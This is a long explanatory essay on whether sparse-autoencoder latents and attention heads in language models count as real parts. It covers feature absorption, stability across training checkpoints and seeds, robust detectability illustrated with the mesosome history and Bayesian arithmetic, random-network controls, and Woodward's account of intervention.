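Chanin and colleagues got the same result by training. They built artificial activations from four known features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature was changed to occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the two occurred together. In real models, they found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that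 others had released, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They probably undercounted, because they included only cases in which the main latent did not fire at all and a single other latent clearly dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases in which several latents together replace the main one.

A high average score can hide this kind of failure. *SAEBench* gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. If the misses were random, the latent would usually fire on the same word in another sentence, but absorption makes it miss the same words repeatedly. If someone uses a latent to detect deceptive text, for example, the cases it misses may be a specific kind of deception that has its own latent.

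Absorption can also run the other way, with general latents swallowing specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this pays. Suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" share a fruit direction, and each adds a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If $k$ fruits are active at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ with no error. A single fruit latent costs $\lambda$ but loses the individual parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

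$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two fruits active the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and with four it is about $1.33\alpha^2$. With only one active, the single latent never wins.

When Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data, the switch occurred near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Their evidence from a real model, Pythia-160M, is less direct. Across families of related nouns, the autoencoder's directions followed the order the theory predicts, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on held-out families. But they chose this measure only after finding that their preregistered measure depended heavily on family size.

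Several groups have since tried to prevent absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes it to training objectives that reward sparsity on each activation separately, and adds a term that favours using the same latents consistently across examples. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text. Both methods reduce absorption. Neither changes the language model, and in the case of "short" a probe could find the S direction all along. So absorption shows that the latent is unstable as a unit, but it isn't evidence against the direction.

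### Do a latent's effects match its triggers?

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the text that activates it, but the label often doesn't describe what the latent does to the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents one score for how well they capture a pattern in the input and another for whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored high on both. Discarding those with low output scores made steering two to three times better. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives anecdotal evidence of a similar mismatch, in which some latents that strongly affected a probe for a grammatical concept had much less effect on the text the model wrote.

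A latent might have an effect that differs from its label but is at least the same every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested for this in Gemma-2-2B. They removed a latent in up to 64 contexts in which it was active and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. They then rescaled each set of changes to a vector $v_i$ of length one and averaged the agreement between all pairs:

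$$A = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

$A$ is 1 if removing the latent always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, and near 0 if the changes are unrelated to one another.

Consistent effects were rare. Across three types of autoencoder, the researchers had enough data to assess 10,632 latents that a selection method had linked to recalling which country a city is in. Only 25 of them pushed the output in one consistent direction. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects that varied within a few directions.

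The researchers also selected latents that are active when the model copies a word or applies a rule given in the prompt. Only three of the 239 selections, made across four tasks, showed a single consistent direction. Yet in one task, removing nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing similar sets of nine chosen at random left it at about 94% on average.

Some of the copying latents may be stable even though their effects on particular tokens vary. A latent that helps to copy a word *should* promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another, and its effect might be perfectly regular when described as "promotes the word to be copied". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that may work in a similar way. They are active on a large share of all text and seem to attach to whatever the current passage is mainly about.

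A sufficiently vague description makes almost anything look stable. For example, "promotes whatever the model should say next" fits every useful latent. A description belongs in the cluster only if an investigator can use it to predict, before running the experiment, what removing the latent will do in a new context. Hoang and colleagues show that a fixed list of promoted tokens usually fails this test, at least at the one layer they studied. They did not test whether a more abstract description would pass.

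### Heads that change jobs

A part might have a clear cluster of properties now and lose it with more training. Researchers can check this in Pythia, a family of open language models, because copies of each model, called checkpoints, were saved throughout training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits across checkpoints in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a simple task. In one task, the model is given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and it should answer "Mary".

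They found that individual heads gained and lost roles while performance held steady. A head that copied names at one checkpoint might do so weakly or not at all later, when other heads had taken over. The overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of very different sizes also tended to use similar algorithms and types of head, though larger models used more components.

More recent studies have measured turnover in other circuits. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and promoting what came next. In three models with about a billion parameters, the set of heads that first did this overlapped with the final set by only about a third. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the heads that make a verb agree with its subject. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15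 produced nearly all of the agreement early on, but by step 18,000 of 143,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the models in that study had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end. Stability may also depend on how specialised a head is. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that heads with general roles were more stable than specialised ones, which often switched roles or became inactive.

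Slater distinguishes instance stability from cliquish stability. A particular head has poor instance stability if it stops being an induction head. The role can still have good cliquish stability, because when any head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, we can expect it to promote the token it attends to. Biologists rely on the same distinction when they study sodium channels, since cells regularly replace the individual proteins.

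A component's effect on the network can also change after another component takes over its role. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) traces three heads in one layer that took over a role in turn. The first contributed early, the second was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the result. The paper interprets this to mean that what a head represents doesn't always determine how the rest of the network uses its output. If so, an investigator who identified one of those two heads by the information it carried would have predicted the wrong effect.

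### Latents across checkpoints and fine-tuning

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for the same kind of split in latents. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched latents that were active on similar text at different checkpoints. Of the latents present at step 1,000 in the smaller model, 43% of those with the most widely spread activity survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest.

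They then picked out about 50 latents in each model that had lasted through most of the checkpoints. What activated these latents was largely settled by step 1,000, within the first 1% of training, but the directions the latents wrote to kept changing long afterwards. When the researchers gave the final latents their old directions from step 1,000, prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the latents altogether (0.90 and 0.52). Anyone who had worked out the latents' effects at step 1,000 would therefore have had to start again.

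The survival figures need some caution. Autoencoders that differ only in seed learn partly different latents, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this makes matching them between checkpoints error-prone. A latent that seems to disappear may still exist but have gone unmatched, and latents with very narrow activity are probably the easiest to miss. An alternative is the *crosscoder*, a single autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses to follow linguistic features through training. Each latent has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and if that vector is long at one checkpoint and close to zero at another, the latent matters only at the first. This removes the need for matching, but only by assuming that a latent is the same thing at every checkpoint.

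Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, seems to disturb less. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of latents in the layer it examined. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a similar method to Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, keeping the autoencoders fixed so that any change in the latents must come from the model. However, a fixed autoencoder can register changes only along the directions it already represents. If a latent stops activating after fine-tuning, the model may have stopped encoding the property or started encoding it along a different direction.

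*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using results like these to reconsider the choice of unit. If the heads change but the algorithm doesn't, the algorithm may be the better unit to study. That depends on what the investigator needs. Someone who wants to explain how language models in general work out who received the drink doesn't need the individual heads to stay the same. But someone who monitors a particular model by watching one head needs that head to keep the same function, and has to check it again after every update.

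## Can the part be detected in independent ways?

A part can have a stable cluster of properties and still be an artifact of the method that found it, since the same method will tend to produce the same properties every time. Craver's second criterion, robust detectability, guards against this by requiring that the part be detectable with several methods that don't share sources of error.

### Several ways of reaching one thing

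Craver took the criterion from William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), Wimsatt calls a thing robust if people can reach it in a variety of independent ways, such as detecting it, measuring it, producing it or deriving it from a theory. He wanted the kind of test working scientists use to tell real results from artefacts, and he accepted that it would sometimes fail. We all use a version of it when we touch something that might be an illusion. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traced the practice back to Aristotle, who valued several explanations of one phenomenon.

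Several imperfect methods are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of detecting a part that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three detect it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

"Robust" also has another meaning, which Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* separates from Wimsatt's. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins pointed out that every usable model of a complex population contains false simplifications. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins put it as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". A biologist can carry out his procedure without making any observations, and the result is a theorem about models, whereas Wimsatt's test is about a thing and usually involves observing or measuring it.

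Eronen uses Wimsatt's version to argue that robust evidence justifies believing that an entity exists, and that the more robust the evidence, the stronger the justification. He doesn't think robustness is necessary for justification, because a single method might be almost completely trustworthy. One of his examples starts in the late 1960s, when Horace Barlow and William Levick were recording from cats' ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Three cells out of hundreds responded slowly and simply tracked the level of light. Barlow and Levick thought it "obviously risky" to call them a distinct type. Decades later, researchers found rare ganglion cells that have their own light-sensitive pigment, and they can now study these cells by staining, electrical recording and knocking out genes. The three cells that Barlow and Levick recorded were very probably of this type.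 The type already existed in the 1960s, but nobody had good reason to believe in it then.

Khalili (2023), in *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism*, argues that agreement between methods isn't enough to show that a part exists. He takes up an objection from Bas van Fraassen, who doubts that science gives us knowledge of things we can't observe. Van Fraassen said that if two kinds of microscope give similar pictures of a blood sample, the inputs must have been similar, but we already knew that because both were blood. It doesn't follow that the blood contains the tiny structure in the pictures.

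Khalili responds by requiring a causal inference as well. We may take an entity as real insofar as *only* its properties could have caused the evidence from the independent methods. Gravitational waves meet this requirement because radio telescopes pick up signs of them in the signals from a pair of orbiting stars, and interferometers on Earth respond to the waves directly. Dark matter currently does not meet it because physicists haven't specified its properties well enough to say what a detector should respond to.

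The extra condition matters for neural networks. A linear probe and a sparse autoencoder might both detect that a layer encodes whether a text is in French. That is good evidence about the layer's content, but something other than the autoencoder's "French" latent could be carrying it. (Franklin-Hall has a more general worry, that no device detects parts as such.)

### The mesosome

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes how bacteriologists once had seemingly robust evidence for a structure that their own procedures had produced. In the early days of electron microscopy, pictures of *Bacillus* cells showed bag-like pockets of membrane. In 1960 Fitz-James called them mesosomes and took them for organelles, the working parts of a cell. He had preserved the bacteria in several ways, had seen the pockets with both light and electron microscopes, and reported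 seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Other biologists later purified mesosomes from several species and were still trying to work out their function in the 1970s.

But the number and size of the mesosomes varied with how people prepared the samples, which isn't how organelles behave. By the mid-1980s, according to Wimsatt, researchers had virtually a recipe book for producing or avoiding them. Preparation made the cell's nuclear material contract and drag folds of the membrane inwards. Damaging the membrane made the folds more likely, and breaking its connections to the nuclear material made them less likely.

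The agreement between light and electron microscopes in Fitz-James's evidence was less independent than it looked, because the samples for both were prepared with the same technique. The two microscopes work by different physics, but neither could correct an error made during preparation.

Historians and philosophers disagree over what changed biologists' minds about mesosomes. Nicolas Rasmussen emphasises that mesosomes didn't behave as biologists thought an organelle should. Sylvia Culp credits robustness, because many techniques kept adding evidence that sample preparation produced mesosomes, while evidence that they were organelles stopped accumulating. Robert Hudson thinks biologists were swayed less by agreement between methods than by one method they considered more reliable than the rest. If Hudson is right, one good method can outweigh several doubtful ones, as Eronen's account allows.

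A conclusion can be true even if all the tests supporting it share a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that genes consist of DNA. They had extracted a substance that could permanently change one type of bacterium into another, and they ran six kinds of test on it, including chemical analysis, digestion with enzymes and absorption of ultraviolet light. All six indicated that the substance was DNA. Critics replied that every test used the same extract, which could have contained up to 5% protein undetected, and that the protein might be causing the change. Avery and his co-workers were right, although the criticism of their evidence was fair.

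### What a second detection is worth

A numerical example shows how much independence matters. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 candidate parts, of which 200 are real. Her method detects 90% of the real ones, or 180, but its false-positive rate is 30%, so it also picks out 240 of the 800 that aren't real. A candidate that passes therefore has a probability of 180/420, or about 0.43, of being real, compared with a prior probability of 0.2.

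She now applies a second method with the same error rates to those 420 candidates. If its errors are independent of the first method's, it detects 162 of the 180 real parts and 72 of the 240 false ones. A candidate that passes both methods then has a probability of 162/234, or 0.69, of being real. But if the second method makes exactly the same errors as the first, it picks out the same 420 candidates, and the probability stays at 0.43.

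| Evidence | Probability that the part is real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One detection | 0.43 |
| Two detections that share every error | 0.43 |
| Two detections, where the second method repeats 60% of the first one's false positives | 0.53 |
| Two independent detections | 0.69 |
| Three independent detections | 0.87 |

The same calculation is shorter with odds. If $H$ is the hypothesis that the part is real, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two independent detections, then

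$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 3 = \frac{9}{4}.$$

Each independent detection triples the odds that the part is real, but a detection that repeats the first one's errors leaves the odds unchanged. Odds of 9 to 4 correspond to a probability of 0.69.

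An investigator usually doesn't know which row of the table applies to her case. Wimsatt warns that failures of independence are often well hidden, and gives the example of intelligence tests. Designers chose questions for newer tests partly because the results agreed with those of older tests, so the agreement between the tests was not independent confirmation.

### What makes two methods independent?

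Eronen, in *Robust Realism for the Life Sciences*, says that methods are maximally independent when they use different kinds of causal mechanism and different theoretical assumptions. For example, Camillo Golgi's method for seeing neurons soaks nervous tissue in chemicals that turn a few cells black, so they show up under an ordinary microscope. An electron microscope fires a beam of electrons through a thin slice of tissue and forms an image from how they scatter. Finding a fault in one of these methods would be no reason to distrust the other. The two estimates of the sodium channel's conductance are independent in the same way.

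Stegenga and Menon call this *ontic independence* and argue that it doesn't guarantee anything. They imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left behind a blond hair and some type A blood. The laboratory tests for hair and blood have nothing important in common, so the clues are ontically independent. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others in each case. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have *both* blond hair and type A blood, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

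They admit that the case is contrived. Their point is that the guarantee comes from a condition on probabilities. Each detection must support $H$ by itself, and the two must satisfy

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H),$$

with the same equation holding when $H$ is false. The example with 1,000 candidates assumed exactly this. The condition lets two methods share an assumption, provided that it is as secure as the theory of light waves. It is hard to use, however, because investigators rarely know these probabilities. Stegenga and Menon also point out that the condition guarantees only *some* gain in probability, which may fall a long way short of a good reason to believe in the entity.

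Schupbach objects in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that probabilistic independence doesn't describe some of the best cases in science. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water jiggle. He tried the pollen of other plants and then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion every time. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the motion came from invisible movements within the liquid.

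These experiments were mostly very similar, and their results weren't independent in Stegenga and Menon's sense. If Perrin was wrong and a vital force in pollen causes the motion, seeing one kind of pollen move would make us expect the next kind to move too. But the experiments were usefully diverse, because each removed a rival explanation. Tests with other pollens ruled out the unusual size and shape of the first plant's grains as the cause, and tests with minerals ruled out the vital force. Schupbach proposes that a new method adds useful diversity if the favoured hypothesis would explain a detection by that method, while a surviving rival would explain a failure to detect.

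Schupbach's advice is easier for a working investigator to follow. She can ask what is most likely to have gone wrong with the first method and choose a second that would give a different result if it had. In the arithmetic above, this means choosing a method that rejects most of the 240 false positives, even if it is otherwise similar to the first. But this helps only with the rival explanations she has thought of. Fitz-James's use of a light microscope addressed the possibility that something about electron microscopes produced the mesosomes, but the preparation could still have produced them.

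### The same autoencoder with a new seed

In many studies of whether latents are robustly detectable, researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, changing only the seed, and count the latents that appear both times. This is the weakest test of independence, because the two runs share the network, the text, the activations, the loss and the assumption that features are directions. It mainly checks whether a latent depends on the seed.

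To count recurring latents, researchers have to decide when two latents are the same. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, the columns of $W_{dec}$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Latents come in no particular order, so an algorithm pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. A pair counts as a match if its similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. At exactly 0.7, only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so the threshold is fairly lenient, but it is still far above the similarity expected by chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random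 ones typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version that also requires the encoder vectors to match. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

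Some of the latents without a match still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A clear meaning therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear in another run.

Agreement depends a good deal on the autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and earlier comparisons on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common. Those autoencoders were smaller and used the ReLU design described earlier. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer design called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. They found that ReLU autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones,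 that adding latents reduced agreement, and that longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose also found a case where results were less independent than they seemed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every autoencoder in the collection from the same seed, so the good matches between layers were probably due in part to the shared starting point.

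### Latents that don't recur and subspaces that do

Comparing only two runs can't show whether a latent recurs half the time or almost always. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in 5% of them or fewer. More training helped, but about 8% still hardly ever recurred after 10 billion tokens.

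Removing the latents that rarely recurred did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing those that recurred reliably, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. Many of the rarely recurring latents responded to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation and word fragments.

Although these latents rarely recur individually, as a group they occupy much the same subspace from run to run. This can happen when a network uses three dimensions of its activation space without favouring any particular directions within them. One autoencoder may learn three directions at right angles, and another may learn the same three after a rotation. For some rotations, no direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so the usual test finds no matches even though the two sets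 span the same three dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed something similar with artificial activations built from 100 known features, 80 with directions of their own and 20 that shared a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

How much this helps depends on the size of the subspace. In GPT-2, the rarely recurring latents effectively span roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions (about 59% to 65%). Two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance, and a region of 450 dimensions is too large to count as a single part. A classifier provides somewhat better evidence. It learned to identify the rarely recurring latents in one run from their directions alone and worked almost as well on other runs, so these latents do tend to lie in a characteristic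 region. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every such latent arises in this way.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried to make the latents themselves recur by adding a small penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M with three seeds and counted only the latents that were still working at the end of training. With the penalty, the share that recurred under the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

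However, most of the latents had stopped working. With $k$ at 40, about 1,700 still worked with the penalty, against 16,384 without it. The *number* of recurring latents therefore rose much less than the share, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,700). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from settling on a smaller set of latents, but they did not check this by training a small autoencoder without the penalty. Their explanation would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller autoencoders agree more.

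A match in direction also doesn't show that two latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing whether removing either matched latent has the same effect on the network's output, and reporting both the number of pairs that pass and the number with high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

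### Methods that share less

Agreement between seeds is in one respect closer to Levins's kind of robustness than to Wimsatt's. Each autoencoder is a simplified model of the same activations, and all are built on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions. To test that assumption, or the activations themselves, researchers need methods that differ in more than the seed.

| Second method | What differs from the first autoencoder | What usually stays the same |
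|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a new seed | Starting weights | Text, activations, sparsity, linearity |
| Autoencoder of another design | How it keeps latents sparse | Text, activations, linearity |
| Transcoder | It predicts a layer's output from the layer's input | Text, sparsity, linearity |
| Linear probe | It learns from labels and needs no sparsity | Activations, linearity |
| Reading the network's weights | It needs no text and no activations | Often linearity |

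A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input rather than reconstructing the output from itself. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, used the same architecture and training for both and changed only this objective. If a transcoder and an autoencoder find the same direction, it probably doesn't depend on which side of the layer the method starts from, but both might still find it because of the text or the preference for sparsity.

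The network's weights provide a more independent check. Each neuron in a layer adds to the layer's output along a fixed direction, which can be read from the weights without running the network on any text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", and that disagreement between seeds is concentrated among the latents that don't line up with a neuron. The latents that do line up have passed a better test than reappearing when training is repeated with a new seed. However, this result may be better evidence about neurons than about features, because neurons build the layer's output and a method for splitting up that output might be expected to find them. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so a part can be easy to detect in independent ways and still be of little use for explaining what the network does.

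Unlike an autoencoder, a probe isn't penalized for using many directions, so its training doesn't encourage feature absorption. The probe detected the S in "short" that the autoencoder's main latent missed. Retraining the autoencoder with a new seed probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the sparsity penalty encourages absorption in every run. But probes and autoencoders use the same activations, and both are designed to find directions. If a network encoded a property in a way that no single direction captures, both could miss it or misrepresent it.

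The activations themselves can also distort the results of every method that uses them. In many language models, a few entries of the activation are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a remedy in which the activations' main direction of variation bypasses the latents, so that the latents only have to account for the rest. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict when the latent would be active. On Pythia-1.4B, the prediction score for the 100 most important latents rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pair of models, where 0.5 is chance. When the two models swapped roles, it rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Changing the seed would not have removed the huge values, just as changing the microscope did not remove the mesosomes.

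### Controls with nothing to find

Bacteriologists eventually learned to produce mesosomes on purpose, which showed them what their results looked like when there was no organelle. Researchers can run a similar check by applying a method to an untrained network, which has the same layers and processes the same text but has random weights and no learned features. If the method gives equally good results on it, those results are poor evidence that the method finds what a trained network has learned.

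Automatic descriptions don't count as independent detection of a part. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, Thomas Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on random networks can have latents with plausible descriptions. One likely reason is that text has patterns of its own. A random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a latent can respond consistently to that word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

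Gerasimov and colleagues then ran the control on agreement between seeds, using the same procedure to train autoencoders on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A large share of latents recurred across seeds on the trained network, but a far smaller share did on the random one, even though many latents there still received high scores for their descriptions. Changing the seed is a weak test of independence, but agreement between seeds helps rule out an important alternative explanation, that the autoencoder would have produced similar latents whatever the network had learned.

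In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and came from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered the most features, at 43%, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts.

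On real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, they used four standard measures to compare fully trained autoencoders with three baselines whose training was restricted. One baseline kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another kept its encoder at random values. The third could change each decoder direction only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above.

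| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well individual latents pick out known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely editing latents changes the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

All four measures start from the same autoencoder, as Avery's six tests all started from the same extract, so the baseline's results on them are not four independent kinds of evidence for its latents. Random directions can do well on these measures partly because there are so many directions. The Gemma autoencoders had 73,728 latents for a space of 2,304 dimensions, so training can often find some combination of latents that scores well.

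However, the baselines are not purely random, because each leaves part of the autoencoder free to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have moved by 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in such a large space. The comparison shows that these measures can't establish that the directions an autoencoder has learned are real features, though some of them may be. Agreement between seeds would be more informative, because two autoencoders with fixed random directions from different seeds would have almost no matches at a threshold of 0.7, however well each scored on the other measures.

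## What does a successful intervention on a part show?

A part can be stable and easy to detect yet play no role in how the system works. For example, the tiny current from the sodium channel's own moving charges is real and measurable, but Craver notes that it apparently plays no role in the nerve cell's electrical activity. His third criterion, intervenability, is that investigators should also be able to use a real part to change other things.

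### Electrons as tools

Ian Hacking had already used this idea to argue that electrons are real. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he recalled asking a physicist who was searching for quarks how he changed the charge on a niobium ball. The physicist said he sprayed it with electrons to lower the charge or positrons to raise it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". On this view, known as entity realism, we can believe in electrons without believing that any one theory of them is entirely true.

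Hacking was persuaded that electrons exist by experiments that use them to study something else. His main example was PEGGY II, an electron gun at Stanford. Its builders used known properties of electrons to make a beam in which most of them had the same spin, and used the beam to study something less certain, a slight asymmetry between left and right in the weak force. Hacking didn't think experiments on electrons themselves settled whether they exist, since people also run experiments on things that turn out not to exist.

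Critics replied that claims about manipulation depend on theory. Nobody sees electrons leave the gun, so the claim that the physicist sprayed *electrons* relies on a theory of what the gun does. Hacking's argument also can't support belief in things that nobody can manipulate, such as distant stars. And people can successfully manipulate things they don't regard as real. Axel Gelfert's counterexamples come from solid-state physics, where engineers routinely use "holes" in semiconductors. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it moves and carries current as if it were a positive particle.

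Craver relies on manipulation less than Hacking did, because it is only one of his five criteria.

The worry about theory also applies to neural networks, in a slightly different form. An experimenter knows exactly which numbers in the network she changed, but she needs a theory of how the network encodes French to tell whether she changed "the French feature".

### What counts as an intervention?

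Most of this literature uses the definition of intervention that the philosopher James Woodward gave in *Making Things Happen* (2003). As Millière and Buckner summarise his view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables stay fixed. Not every way of changing X counts as an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether a barometer's reading causes storms. We should move the needle by hand. If we instead lowered the air pressure over the whole region, the reading would change and a storm might well follow, but the reading wouldn't have caused it.

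Woodward's conditions exclude the bad experiment. An intervention on X with respect to Y must

1. set the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes;
2. affect Y only through X, if at all;
3. be independent of any other cause of Y that doesn't work through X.

For example, a drug trial breaks the second condition if the patients who get the drug also get better nursing. It breaks the third if doctors give the drug mainly to patients who were already recovering.

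Experimenters can meet the first and third conditions more easily in a neural network than in almost any other system, because they can overwrite an activation on any input they like. The second is harder to meet and depends on what X is. In the toy network with three overlapping directions, a text that contains only code has the activation (−1, 1.73). Adding 1 along the French direction gives (0, 1.73). The French latent is still at zero, but the code latent has fallen from 2 to 1.5. Any change in the network's output is therefore due to code, so the experimenter has failed to intervene on French despite setting the activation exactly as intended.

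*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a similar effect in real autoencoders, where steering along one latent's direction also recruits nearby directions. If those neighbours promote the same behaviour, weaker steering is enough to produce it. The experimenter may then attribute the behaviour to one latent when several contributed to it.

Craver uses Woodward's idea to say what parts do. Biophysicists explain the sodium channel's inactivation with a ball on the end of a protein chain, which blocks the pore. Craver takes this to mean, in part, that cutting the chain would prevent inactivation. An intervention like this shows that the blockage depends on the ball, not just that the ball is present whenever the channel is blocked.

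### From presence to role

Researchers who study networks often establish one claim about a part and then write as if they had shown a stronger one. Hu and colleagues distinguish several of these claims, which can be ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe can read it from the activations | The network may not use it |
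| The information is used | Removing it changes the network's behaviour | The network may get it from somewhere other than the part under study |
| The part is causally relevant | Ablating or patching the part changes the behaviour | The part may do something other than what its label suggests |
| The part plays a particular role | Interventions change the downstream quantities that the role predicts, and leave others alone | The part may play a different role on other inputs |

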